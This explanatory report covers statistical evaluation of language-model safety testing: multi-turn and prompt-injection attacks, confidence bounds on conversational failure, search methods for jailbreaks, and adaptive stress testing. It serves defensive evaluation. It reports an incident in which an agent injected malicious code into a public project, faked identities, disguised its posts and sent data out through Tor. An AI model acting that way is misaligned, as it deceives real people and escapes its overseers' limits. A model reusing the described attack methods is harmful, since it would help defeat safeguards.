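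An attacker can split a forbidden request into parts that each look acceptable, just as the two salary emails in the earlier borderline cases revealed private data only when read together. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls this kind of failure conversational risk accumulation. A filter that scores each message separately can approve all of them while the conversation as a whole becomes unsafe. An attacker can also escalate gradually, so that the model has already gone along with the reasoning behind a harmful request by the time the request is explicit.

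Some instructions don't come from the user. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, point out that agents mix trusted instructions with untrusted text, so a sentence in an email or on a web page can change what an agent does later. If the office assistant has a memory, that sentence may still affect it days afterwards, in a conversation with someone else. Once an outsider has read the payroll file, the company can't undo the leak.

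Memory alone may change the failure rate. *Remembering More, Risking More* found, using human labels, that an agent failed in 9.7% of its answers without memory and 20.7% with it, about twice as often. These rates may not hold for the agent's ordinary work.

### From a rate per turn to a rate per conversation

Let $h_t$ be the chance that the assistant fails at turn $t$ if it hasn't failed earlier. The chance of at least one failure in $k$ turns is

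$$P_k = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{k}(1-h_t).$$

In the simplest case, $h_t$ is the same at every turn. If it is 0.5%, the upper bound from the 600 prompts, then $P_{50} = 1 - 0.995^{50} \approx 22\%$. The clean result is therefore compatible with a leak in more than one in five conversations of 50 turns.

Bringing the 50-turn figure down to 0.5% would require a rate of about 0.01% per turn, and testers would need about 29,900 clean turns to rule out a higher rate. They could instead use the same number of turns to run 598 complete 50-turn conversations. If all 598 were clean, the upper bound on the failure rate per conversation would be 0.5%, even if the turns within a conversation differed or influenced one another. The testers would only need to draw the conversations independently from a distribution they can describe.

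The same compounding affects mathematical guarantees. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) notes that a guaranteed probability $p$ of staying safe on each turn shrinks to $p^k$ over $k$ turns. To get a stronger guarantee, the paper sorts turns into modes, or regions of similar meaning. It bounds the turns within each mode and the moves between modes separately, then takes the worst sequence a conversation could follow.

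For example, suppose 45 turns concerned meeting times, with a failure rate of 0.01% per turn, and five concerned payroll, with a rate of 0.5%. If changing the subject added no risk, the chance of at least one failure in the 50 turns would be 2.9%. But an attacker could ask about payroll on every turn, which would bring the chance back to 22% unless something limits such requests.

The rate per turn can change during a conversation. If the assistant never leaked in its first 20 turns but had a 2% chance of leaking at each later one, a single-turn test would never find a leak, yet 45% of 50-turn conversations would contain one. The rate can also fall, for instance if a model that has just refused a request is more likely to refuse similar ones.

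As with repeated tries at a single prompt, it also matters whether the failures are concentrated in a few conversations. If an average of 0.5% of conversations leak per turn, the share that leak at least once in 50 turns could be anywhere from 0.5%, if the same conversations leak every time, to 25%, if none leaks twice.

### Comparisons on the same models

Most published comparisons find that models fail more often in conversations than on single prompts. In 2024, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* reported that people attacking over several turns succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests. Reported success rates for automated single-turn attacks on the same defences were in the single digits. The comparison changed both the attacker and the number of turns, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference.

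In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) used automated single-turn and multi-turn attacks to test eight models whose weights anyone can download. They did this work for the technology company Cisco. Multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn attacks. Their success rate reached 92.78% on Mistral Large-2, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, extended the work to 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The test used roughly 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks across more than 1,400 conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. Cisco reports attack success rates from 2.19% to 64.91% for single-turn attacks and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. The two tests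 ranked the models differently, so a buyer who looked only at single-turn scores could choose a model that does worse in conversation.

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite reversed the usual pattern. Parsers VC's *Frontier AI Models Vulnerable to Multi-Turn Attacks* gives Cisco's figures for it as 34.05% on single prompts and 7.89% over several turns, the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15 models. A good multi-turn result therefore can't replace a single-turn test either. Cisco sells security products for AI, which gives it an interest in alarming results. Each conversation also included about five attacks, so the outcomes may be related and the multi-turn rates may be less certain than rates from 7,000 independent attacks.

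Multi-turn attacks usually succeed more often than single-turn ones, and part of the gap may come from having more tries. *AutoAdv* (2025) describes an automated attacker that succeeded 35% of the time in one turn and 86% of the time over five, and attributes the rise to feedback and gradual build-up. But if every request had a 35% chance of success on each of five independent tries, 88% would succeed at least once ($1 - 0.65^5$), or fewer if some requests are harder than others. Without a comparison against five separate single-turn tries, we can't tell how much the conversation contributed.

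*MT-JailBench* compared five existing multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, giving each attack the same limits on turns, retries, messages to the target and attack strategies. Some attacks lost much of their advantage under these limits, and the measured success rates also changed when a different judge scored the same responses. The researchers then combined parts of two attacks into a new one that did better than both on 19 of 21 models. A model that withstands the published multi-turn attacks may therefore still fail against a new combination of their parts.

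*MultiBreak* (2026) found that the gap between single-turn and multi-turn attack success grew with the number of turns. But it grouped requests by how many turns a successful attack had needed, so the groups with more turns may contain the requests that were hardest to get through in a single prompt. That could explain some of the gap's growth.

*M2S* (2025) rewrote multi-turn attacks as single prompts, which worked at least as well as the original conversations on many models. This suggests that the back-and-forth isn't always necessary. The invented report's testers could have covered some multi-turn attacks by adding condensed versions to their 600 prompts. But they would first have needed conversations to condense, and a condensed prompt can't reproduce an attack that depends on what the assistant says or does along the way.

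### C3LLM and the risk over a distribution of conversations

A success rate on a fixed list of conversations doesn't extend to conversations outside the list. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) addresses this with C3LLM, a method that defines a probability distribution over conversations, samples from it and computes a confidence interval for the failure rate.

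The main experiments used 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, 28 of them chemical or biological and 40 about cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote questions about people or books connected with it, and the researchers kept 100 questions. They linked two questions if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was between 0.4 and 0.8, so that linked questions were related but not nearly identical.

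A conversation $\gamma$ is a sequence of five different questions. Its probability depends on the rule for choosing them, and Wang and colleagues used four rules:

- Random questions: each question is equally likely to come next, and has a 20% chance of carrying extra text designed to jailbreak the model.
- Linked questions: the rule picks the last question at random and works backwards along the links.
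- Linked questions with a harmful ending: the same, except that the last question must be close in meaning to the harmful goal.
- Adapting to refusals: after an answer, linked questions at least as close to the goal get 2.5 times the weight of those further away, and after a refusal the weights swap.

For each goal and rule, the quantity of interest is

$$\Pr_{\gamma \sim D}\left[\,\exists\, i : J(r_i) = 1\,\right],$$

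the chance that at least one reply in a conversation from the distribution $D$ reveals the harmful target, according to the judge $J$. The judge was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers sampled 50 conversations and calculated a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a two-sided version of the exact bound for the 600 prompts. With no failures in 50 conversations, the interval runs from 0 to 7.1%. The one-sided bound would be 5.8%, because it doesn't reserve half of the permitted error for the lower limit.

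The table shows the median limits for the cybercrime goals under three of the rules.

| Model | Random questions, some with jailbreak text | Linked questions with a harmful ending | Adapting to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier (Amazon) | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 8.6–31.4% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
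| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

The models are no longer current, but the pattern is informative. DeepSeek-R1 failed most often on random questions with jailbreak text, while Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b failed more often in connected conversations. On the chemical and biological goals, Claude Sonnet 4's interval was 0.1–10.6% under every rule. A tester who used only those goals would have expected the model to do much better on cybercrime than it did.

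Each interval bounds the average failure rate for one goal under one rule. The 95% guarantee doesn't extend to the medians. A low average can also leave a large number of failing conversations. There are about nine billion ways to choose five different questions in order from 100. If all were equally likely, an upper bound of 7.1% would still allow about 640 million to fail. An attacker who finds one failing conversation can use it every time, whatever the average, yet University of Washington's *How catastrophic is your LLM?* presents the method as an answer to the lack of "confidence bounds on worst-case conversational risks".

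The certificates also don't cover questions outside the graph. The adaptive rule depends on whether the model refused but not on what it said, so it can't follow up on a revealing detail. The experiments involved no tools, and the intervals assume the judge's verdicts are correct. Wang and colleagues explain that their method can use other distributions, including one in which a second language model rewrites the questions as the conversation develops. A company could therefore base a distribution for the office assistant on its users' real conversations, but the resulting bound would apply to ordinary use and not to an attacker who behaves differently.

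Wang and colleagues also compared their lower limits with the failure rate when they sent each question separately. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the lower limit was more than five percentage points higher in 95 of 160 combinations of goal and rule. That number fell to 16 when they used fixed five-question conversations as the baseline, so much of the first difference may arise because a five-question conversation gives the model five chances to fail. They acknowledge that the baselines aren't directly comparable.

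Models also sometimes refused a harmful question on its own but answered it after other questions, even loosely related ones. In a test on one randomly chosen goal, lengthening the conversation from one question to nine generally raised the limits for Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The limits changed little for gpt-oss-120b, or for Mistral Large, which already failed often in short conversations. Nine questions are far less context than a working day in which the assistant reads dozens of email threads, so these results can't show what happens over contexts of that length.

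### From conversations to agents

An agent can fail without writing a harmful answer, so testers have to record its actions as well as its words. *CART* does this with mock tools, which log what the agent tries to do and cause no real harm. Its search adapts each test based on earlier results. For every target that had a baseline, this found more failures than replaying fixed prompts did. In some examples, a model handled a prompt safely when it was sent directly, but an adapted version led to an unsafe action.

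The study compares adaptive tests with fixed ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of giving a model tools. The researchers stress that an adaptive search like this one also doesn't estimate failure rates in deployment. Mock tools are limited too, because an agent can take only the actions that the testers have built into them.

### Ten agent runs in 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents access to the real internet while they tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs involving seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, some aimed at real people.

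In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Willison (2026) reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline from AISI's technical report.

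At a rate of 10 affected runs in 122, a set of 20 independent runs would have had no affected runs about 18% of the time ($(112/122)^{20} \approx 0.18$). But this overall rate combines models with very different results. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, across nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Chance of 20 clean runs at that rate |
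|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (2.9%) | 56% |
| All seven models | 122 | 10 (8.2%) | 18% |

The other five models had 44 runs in total, all of them clean. If AISI divided those runs evenly, each model had about nine, and a model that took such actions as often as Mythos 5 would have nine clean runs about 12% of the time. So the clean runs are weak evidence that any one of the five is safer than Mythos 5.

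These calculations assume independent runs, but the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them. When failures cluster like this, they fall into fewer sets, so the chance that a set of 20 runs has no failures is higher than the calculated 18%. Testers who want independent runs need to reset everything an agent can change, including anything it has left on the internet.

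AISI discovered the behaviour through its general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. A judge that checked only whether the agents had solved the challenge would have missed it. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour and may find failures in some that appeared to have none.

The 8.2% rate can't be applied to a deployed assistant. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It didn't specifically tell the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable within the intended limits, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed.

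Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions, whereas AISI says it didn't anticipate their extent or severity. Either way, a test without internet access, or one that ended after the first reply, would have given these agents no opportunity to attack real targets, so a clean result would not have shown whether they would do so.

### Matching the test to the deployment

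Only some differences between a test and a deployment weaken a clean result. If testers switch off the filters and still find no failures, turning them back on is unlikely to cause failures on the same inputs. But if they withhold a tool, limit the conversation to one turn or block outgoing email, they may have removed the conditions under which the assistant would fail.

A company should make these comparisons for the longest and most permissive use it allows, because an average session may be much shorter and have fewer tools. The last column shows the comparisons for the 600 prompts in the invented report.

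| What to match | Question to ask | The 600 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Did the testers use the same model version, instructions and settings? | Not stated |
| Filters | Were the same input and output filters switched on? | Not stated |
| Tools and data | Could the assistant use the same tools and reach realistic private data? | It had email, but the report doesn't state how many attempts reached private data |
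| Outside text | Could emails, files and tool results carry instructions from an attacker? | Not tested |
| Length | Did the test include conversations and documents as long as those in real use? | One turn each |
| Memory | Could earlier sessions affect later ones, as they would in use? | No, each prompt started afresh |
| Permissions | Could the assistant send, delete or share things without approval, as it can in use? | Not stated |
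| Lasting effects | Did anyone check the mail log, files and accounts after each run? | Not stated |
| Unit of the result | Is the failure rate per prompt, per conversation or per completed task? | Per prompt |

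## Assessing how the search chose its attempts

Since the formula for the upper bound doesn't apply to the three campaigns in the invented report, how much we can learn from them depends on how well the experts searched. Experts can find no failure because the assistant is safe, but also because they followed a misleading clue, had no clue to follow or ran out of attempts.

### How a search misses a failure that exists

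The braking controller is easy to search because the smallest gap shrinks steadily as the car ahead brakes harder. A program that keeps making changes that lower the score will reach the crash.

Suppose the engineers partly repair the controller, so that it brakes at 7 m/s² instead of 6 whenever the car ahead brakes harder than 8. The smallest gap still falls to 1.7 metres at 8, but jumps to 5.0 metres at 8.5. It then shrinks to 1.4 metres at 10, and the cars crash at 11. A program that raises the braking in steps of 0.5 and turns back when the score rises will stop at 8 and never reach the crash. It has stopped at a local minimum, an input that scores lower than its neighbours but not the lowest overall. Starting from several inputs helps, since a search that starts at 10 finds the crash in two steps.

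A score can also hide progress. One rule for a simulated automatic transmission says that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first four. To break the rule, an input has to keep the engine below 3,000 and still get the car above 35 in those four seconds. The standard score is the larger of how far the engine goes over 3,000 and how far the car stays under 35. If the engine peaks at 3,500, the score is 500 whether the car reaches 20 or 34, so it doesn't reflect the extra speed. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, call this the scale problem. One of the programs they describe, ForeSee, tries to avoid it by working on one part of the rule at a time.

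A language model's responses may not show which prompts came closer to causing a failure. If the office assistant returns the same refusal to every attempt, the judge gives every attempt the same score, and the search has nothing to improve on. Suppose a leak requires a pretext that gets the assistant to open the payroll file and a phrase that gets it to send the file to an outsider. One prompt in 100 contains a pretext that works, and one in 100 contains a phrase that works, so one in 10,000 contains both. If the score changes only when a leak occurs, 600 attempts have about a 6% chance of finding one. If the score also improves when the assistant opens the file, the search can keep the successful pretext and vary the rest, which raises the chance to about 98%. The assistant is equally unsafe in both cases. Testers can therefore help the search by scoring what the assistant does as well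 as what it writes.

Developers sometimes prove that their search method will eventually find a failing input if one exists. This guarantee doesn't show whether a search that has already stopped was long enough. Even random sampling has it, because the chance of missing every failing input approaches zero as the number of attempts grows. But if one input in a million fails, 1,500 random attempts will miss every failing input 99.85% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes about three million attempts.

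### Clean results known to be wrong

We rarely find out how often searches miss real failures, but the yearly ARCH competition between falsification programs provides some evidence. Each program usually gets ten runs per requirement, of up to 1,500 simulations each, and the organisers recheck most of the counterexamples. Once any program finds a counterexample to a requirement, we know that every run that found none missed a real failure.

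One requirement is the speed limit described earlier, which is 120 for the first 20 seconds. The table gives the 2026 results when all the programs had to use the same input format.

| Program | How it searches | Runs that found a violation | Average simulations in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Draws inputs at random | 0 of 10 | – |
| ARIsTEO | Searches a learned approximation of the system | 0 of 10 | – |
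| ATheNA | Combines the usual score with one an engineer wrote | 0 of 10 | – |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Predicts which inputs are worth trying | 5 of 10 | 1,132 |
| ForeSee | Works on parts of the requirement separately | 8 of 10 | 473 |
| CRLFal | Learns from feedback during each simulation | 10 of 10 | 31 |
| GLLMPro | Asks OpenAI's GPT-5 to propose inputs | 10 of 10 | 1 |

Of these 70 runs, 37 found no violation. Three runs of Ψ-TaLiRo would all find none about one time in eight. Three runs of ARIsTEO would probably all find none, and repeating them would only make a wrong conclusion look better supported.

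Full throttle throughout breaks the limit by only 0.2, so the failing inputs probably occupy a small part of the input space. ATheNA's handwritten score directed the search towards that part by rewarding high throttle and low braking, but none of its ten runs found a failure. CRLFal found one in every run with a limit of 100 simulations per run, so a large budget wasn't necessary. Ψ-TaLiRo had to share its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for the transmission, which put it at a disadvantage.

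GLLMPro gave GPT-5 the requirement and the names of the inputs. The word "throttle" may have been enough to suggest the answer, or GPT-5's training data may have included this public benchmark. GLLMPro took 161 simulations on average to break a rule about fourth gear, while random sampling took 48. Khandait and colleagues declare no overall winner, and some teams tuned their programs for each requirement, so we can't tell from the results which program would do best on a new system.

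The results can also change from year to year. In the part of the competition where teams choose their own input format, ARIsTEO broke a combined speed rule in all ten runs in 2025 and in none in 2026. Random sampling broke the same rule every time, after about 59 simulations on average. Another rule requires a steam condenser's pressure to stay between 87 and 87.5 for the last five seconds of a run. No program broke it in the 2026 results, but *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists a program called FReaK that broke it in all ten runs, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK didn't enter in 2026, so someone who read only that year's results could easily think the condenser was safe. Since teams chose their own formats, some programs may have found no failure because they searched a narrower set of inputs.

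Even a statistical bound can be wrong. Part-X, which estimates the share of inputs that fail, also took part in the 2025 competition. On the second-gear rule with the fixed input format, random sampling needed 74 simulations on average to find a violation, which implies that a little over 1% of inputs fail. Part-X itself found a violation in all ten runs, yet the competition's results give its 95% upper bound on the failing share as zero. A reader who saw only that bound would have no reason to doubt it, and Khandait and colleagues don't analyse these bounds in depth.

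A red-team report on a real assistant is more like SB2, an artificial benchmark that none of the competing programs broke in 2025 or 2026. We can't tell from these results whether SB2's requirement holds or all the programs missed the same failure.

### Near misses behind identical refusals

Some refusals are closer to failure than others, although they look the same to a tester. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, sent 100 harmful requests to four small open-weight models. When each model always chose its most likely next token, none of the 400 responses was harmful. The researchers then followed other likely continuations for a few tokens, keeping at most two choices at each step, and added up the probability of those that a judge called harmful. The result was 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.211 for Mistral 7B, about a hundred times as high.

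A search can use this hidden probability to choose its attempts even when every visible response is a refusal. The researchers tried 18 jailbreak templates on 30 of the requests. Choosing the template with the highest hidden probability for each request made attacks between 2.6 and 7.4 times as successful as choosing one at random. The method needs the model's token probabilities, so an outsider who sees only the text can't use it. It also relies on a judge to assess very short continuations, which may show whether the model is starting to comply but not whether the full answer would be harmful.

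Kapoor and colleagues then used the hidden probability to guide an attack program that writes variations of promising prompts and discards the others. Over 120 runs per model, they compared this version with the usual one, which uses a judge's score instead.

| Model under attack | Judge-guided search succeeded | Probability-guided search succeeded | At least one succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 64.2% | 73.3% | 81.7% |
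| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.3% | 38.3% | 51.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.8% | 62.5% | 74.2% |

Each search found attacks that the other missed. On Qwen, for example, 18.3% of the paired runs succeeded only with the hidden probability and 13.3% only with the judge. A company that used only one search would have recorded some runs as clean where the other search found an attack.

Part of the gain may come just from searching twice, though. If two judge-guided runs on Qwen each had an independent 33.3% chance of success, at least one would succeed 55.6% of the time, which is more than the 51.7% for the two different searches. Real runs on the same request probably aren't independent, since some requests are harder than others, so a second judge-guided run would help less than that calculation suggests. To measure what the second signal adds, testers should compare two different searches with two runs of the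 same one.

In the same experiment, the probability-guided search found a successful attack on the DeepSeek model in 73.3% of runs. When the program also used the probability score to choose which attack to return, the returned attack worked in only 31.7% of runs. In another 41.6% of runs, the search found a successful attack but returned one that failed. Testers should therefore score every attempt, not only the one the program selects.

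### Searches that repeat themselves

A search that follows its own score too closely may keep sending nearly the same prompt. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a program to write prompts that would make a language model produce toxic text, and rewarded it for variety as well as success. When they removed the reward for variety, the program settled on repetitive prompts and none of the resulting text was toxic. If they had run just that version, they would have found no failure after trying only a narrow range of prompts.

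*Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) went further by rewarding prompts that differed from earlier ones. Its search program reported successes in a case where human testers had found none. But some of the successes listed in the paper look harmless, so the classifier that scored them may have been wrong. When a search reports more failures than human testers did, someone should read the transcripts before concluding that the search was better or that the testers missed something.

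CART, the adaptive program from Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft, requires each new prompt to differ from earlier ones in features such as topic, language, role or format. It also records what changed, so a reviewer can check whether 100 attempts used different ideas or reworded the same one. The invented report includes no such record for its campaigns.

An adaptive search can also neglect a whole topic. After an initial pass through its risk categories, CART mostly chooses between them by Thompson sampling. If a category has produced $f$ failures in $n$ tests, the program draws a guess at its failure rate from the distribution

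$$\text{Beta}(f+1,\ n-f+1)$$

and tests the category with the highest guess. Suppose a search of the office assistant has found five leaks in 20 prompts about customer records and none in 20 about salaries. If these were the only two categories, the program would choose salaries next only about 1% of the time. That is sensible for finding more leaks quickly. But after 1,000 attempts the company might report that it had found no salary leaks, when it had sent only about 20 or 30 prompts about salaries. The company should report how many attempts each topic received. The problem is smaller when no category produces a failure, because the rule then favours whichever category has had the fewest tests.

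### Attack prompts that do worse than plain requests

Rewriting harmful requests with jailbreak techniques usually makes models fail more often, but not always. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful requests to eight openly available models, both as written and rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% to 18.7% overall, but fell for Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Testers who had tried only the rewritten requests on those three models would have underestimated how often the models respond unsafely.

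The results don't show why this happened. The models may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or they may have recognised the jailbreak and refused because of its form. In either case, an attacker might do better with a plainer prompt. The judge may also have misclassified unusual responses, since it made many errors on a human-labelled sample. Each model answered only 264 plain requests, so a small fall could be due to chance.

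The success rate also depended on the technique. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, while encoded text, direct orders to ignore the rules and small wording changes did so 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. A team that knew only the weaker techniques could have sent thousands of prompts without learning much about the stronger ones. Maple and colleagues used fixed, single-turn attacks that didn't adapt to the model's replies, so their figures don't show what a persistent attacker could achieve.

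Testers can check whether their attacks work better than the plain request by sending that request as many times as the search sent prompts. Repetition alone can produce failures, as the earlier experiments with Llama 2 showed. If the search does no better than repetition, it did not usefully adapt its prompts to the target.

### Reading the campaign logs

Suppose the company that tested the office assistant now releases logs of its three campaigns. It has also sent a plain request for the payroll file 100 times, and the assistant opened the file 11 times but never sent it.

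| | Campaign 1 | Campaign 2 | Campaign 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 150 | 100 | 120 |
| Distinct approaches | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Messages that got the assistant to open the payroll file | 0 | 12 | 42 |
| Drafts addressed to an outsider but not sent | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The first expert mostly reworded two ideas and never got the assistant to open the file, although plain requests succeeded 11% of the time. The assistant may have recognised the expert's messages as attacks. The campaign is good evidence that those two ideas don't work, but it has little bearing on other ideas.

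The second expert tried more approaches but got the assistant to open the file about as often as the plain request did, in 12% of attempts. There is no sign that the expert found a more effective approach, so we should treat this campaign as little stronger evidence than 100 ordinary requests for the file.

The third expert made progress. The assistant opened the file in 35% of attempts and drafted six emails that would have been leaks if sent. These near misses could guide the expert's next attempts, which makes this campaign the most informative of the three. They are also the best reason to worry about the assistant. If five of the six drafts came in the last 30 messages, the expert stopped while the attack was improving, and the company should continue the campaign before reporting that it found nothing.

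All three experts had the same target and the same method, which was typing messages as users. For the next campaign, the company could learn more from someone who attacks through incoming email than from a fourth expert who types requests.

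## Applying adaptive stress testing and rare-event estimation to language models

The campaign logs record how close each expert came to causing a leak, but not how likely anyone else is to send the same messages. Control engineers can often answer the equivalent question because they have a model of how likely different disturbances are. Adaptive stress testing uses such a model to search for the most likely failure, and rare-event estimation uses it to estimate how often failures happen. Researchers have tried both methods on language models. Much of the mathematics still applies, but it is hard to build an equivalent model of how likely users are to send different messages.

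### Searching for the most likely failure

Engineers first used adaptive stress testing on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, which advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A search that ignores probability can make such a system fail by having both pilots do absurd things, but engineers learn more from a near-collision that could happen on an ordinary flight.

The method divides a simulated flight into steps. At each step the simulation is in some state $s$, such as the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. The search program chooses a disturbance $x$, which might be a pilot's manoeuvre or a sensor error. The collision-avoidance system reacts, the simulation moves to its next state, and the program receives a reward:

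$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the system fails,} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without a failure,} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every other step.} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a bonus for causing a failure, $d$ measures how far the run stayed from one, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability of the disturbance in that state. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the last line is a penalty that grows as the disturbance becomes less likely. Over a whole run, these penalties sum to the log probability of the entire sequence of disturbances. If the bonus is large enough, any failure scores higher than no failure, and a likely failure scores higher than an unlikely one.

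In the braking example, suppose two sequences end in a crash. In one, the car ahead brakes hard once, which has a probability of 1 in 100, and otherwise drives normally. In the other, it makes three unusual moves, each with a probability of 1 in 20. Ignoring the small penalties for normal driving, the totals are $\ln 0.01 = -4.6$ and $3 \ln 0.05 = -9.0$. The program gets a higher reward for the single hard stop, which is 80 times as likely. It usually finds such sequences by reinforcement learning, repeating the simulation many times and more often making the choices that earned high rewards.

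Adaptive stress testing finds one sequence that ends in failure and estimates that sequence's probability, which isn't the overall failure rate. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) note in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that searches of this kind tend to settle on a single failure and leave others unexplored.

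### ASTPrompter

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, used adaptive stress testing to look for ordinary-looking text that leads a language model to produce unsafe content. The state is the conversation so far, and the disturbance is the next piece of text, which an attacking language model writes. The model under attack then continues the conversation. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, estimates the probability that the result is unsafe. If $s$ is the conversation, $a$ the attacker's text, $r$ the response and $G$ the classifier's score, the reward is

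$$R = \alpha\, G(r) + \zeta\, G(a, r) + \gamma\, \frac{\log p(a \mid s)}{\text{length}(a)}.$$

The first term scores the response alone. The second scores the attacker's text and the response together, because each can be harmless alone but unsafe combined with the other. The third is the average log-probability per token that the model under attack assigns to the attacker's text. This is the negative logarithm of the text's perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a text is under a model. Raising $\gamma$ pushes the attacker towards more predictable text.

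Preference training replaces reinforcement learning here. The attacker writes two continuations of the same conversation, the model under attack responds to both, and the program ranks the continuations by reward. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write text like the higher-ranked one. The improved attacker writes new pairs, and the process repeats.

The conversations began with text from a set of 3,103 Reddit samples, and the researchers removed openings that Llama Guard classified as unsafe. Each test conversation lasted three turns. The table shows the results against Llama 3.1 8B.

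| Source of the attacking text | Typical perplexity | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39 | 39.0% |
| A model fine-tuned on prompts from a toxicity benchmark | 34 | 7.4% |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attack | 83 | 5.7% |
| Hostile prompts written by people | 72 | 3.0% |
| An ordinary copy of the same model | 21 | 2.6% |

ASTPrompter caused unsafe responses about five times as often as the best alternative. A tester who sampled only 50 of the ordinary copy's continuations would have had about a 27% chance of finding them all safe.

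Hardy and colleagues understate the difference between their attack and ordinary text when they conclude that it causes almost no change in perplexity. Perplexity is an average per token. ASTPrompter's is 1.8 times that of the ordinary copy, which compounds over 20 tokens to a factor of about 160,000 in probability. Dividing by length also removes the usual penalty for long sequences. ASTPrompter therefore finds fluent attacks, but not necessarily the most probable ones, which the original method looks for.

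The results depended heavily on the attacker. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the average unsafety score was 0.07 with an attacker based on TinyLlama, a model of about one billion parameters, and 0.70 with one based on Mistral 7B. A clean or nearly clean result from the weaker attacker would have been misleading. Llama Guard assigned the scores in both training and the final test, so the attackers may have learned to exploit its mistakes as well as the models' weaknesses.

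These experiments used text-continuation models of at most about 8 billion parameters that hadn't been tuned to follow instructions. Quite different attacks may be needed for an assistant that has learned to refuse. A more basic limitation is that $p(a \mid s)$ describes what the model itself would be likely to write, which may have little to do with what people send it. The two could be fairly close for an untuned model continuing a Reddit thread but far apart for the office assistant. For example, the model might assign a very low probability to a request that mentions three colleagues and an internal file name, even if users send such requests every week.

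The company could better estimate how likely an input is by training a small language model on its own emails and past requests. Adaptive stress testing could then look for the most ordinary email that causes a leak. This would suit a claim about accidental leaks, but it would be less useful for a claim about attacks by an outsider, who will use any wording that works and has no reason to prefer common wording unless a filter blocks strange text.

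### Correcting for a deliberately biased test

A search for likely failures still doesn't tell us how often the system fails. Importance sampling does, and it allows the tester to concentrate on dangerous inputs. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an input in real use and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. Then

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\right].$$

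The tester draws inputs from $q$ and weights each failure by $p(x)/q(x)$. If the tester draws an input 100 times as often as it occurs in use, each failure on it counts as a hundredth of a failure.

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard on one trip in 10,000, and the tester makes it brake hard on half of 1,000 simulated trips. If 100 trips end in a crash, all of them with hard braking, each crash has a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$. The estimated crash rate is $100 \times 0.0002 / 1{,}000$, or one trip in 50,000. With ordinary random testing, the tester would need 50,000 trips on average to see one crash.

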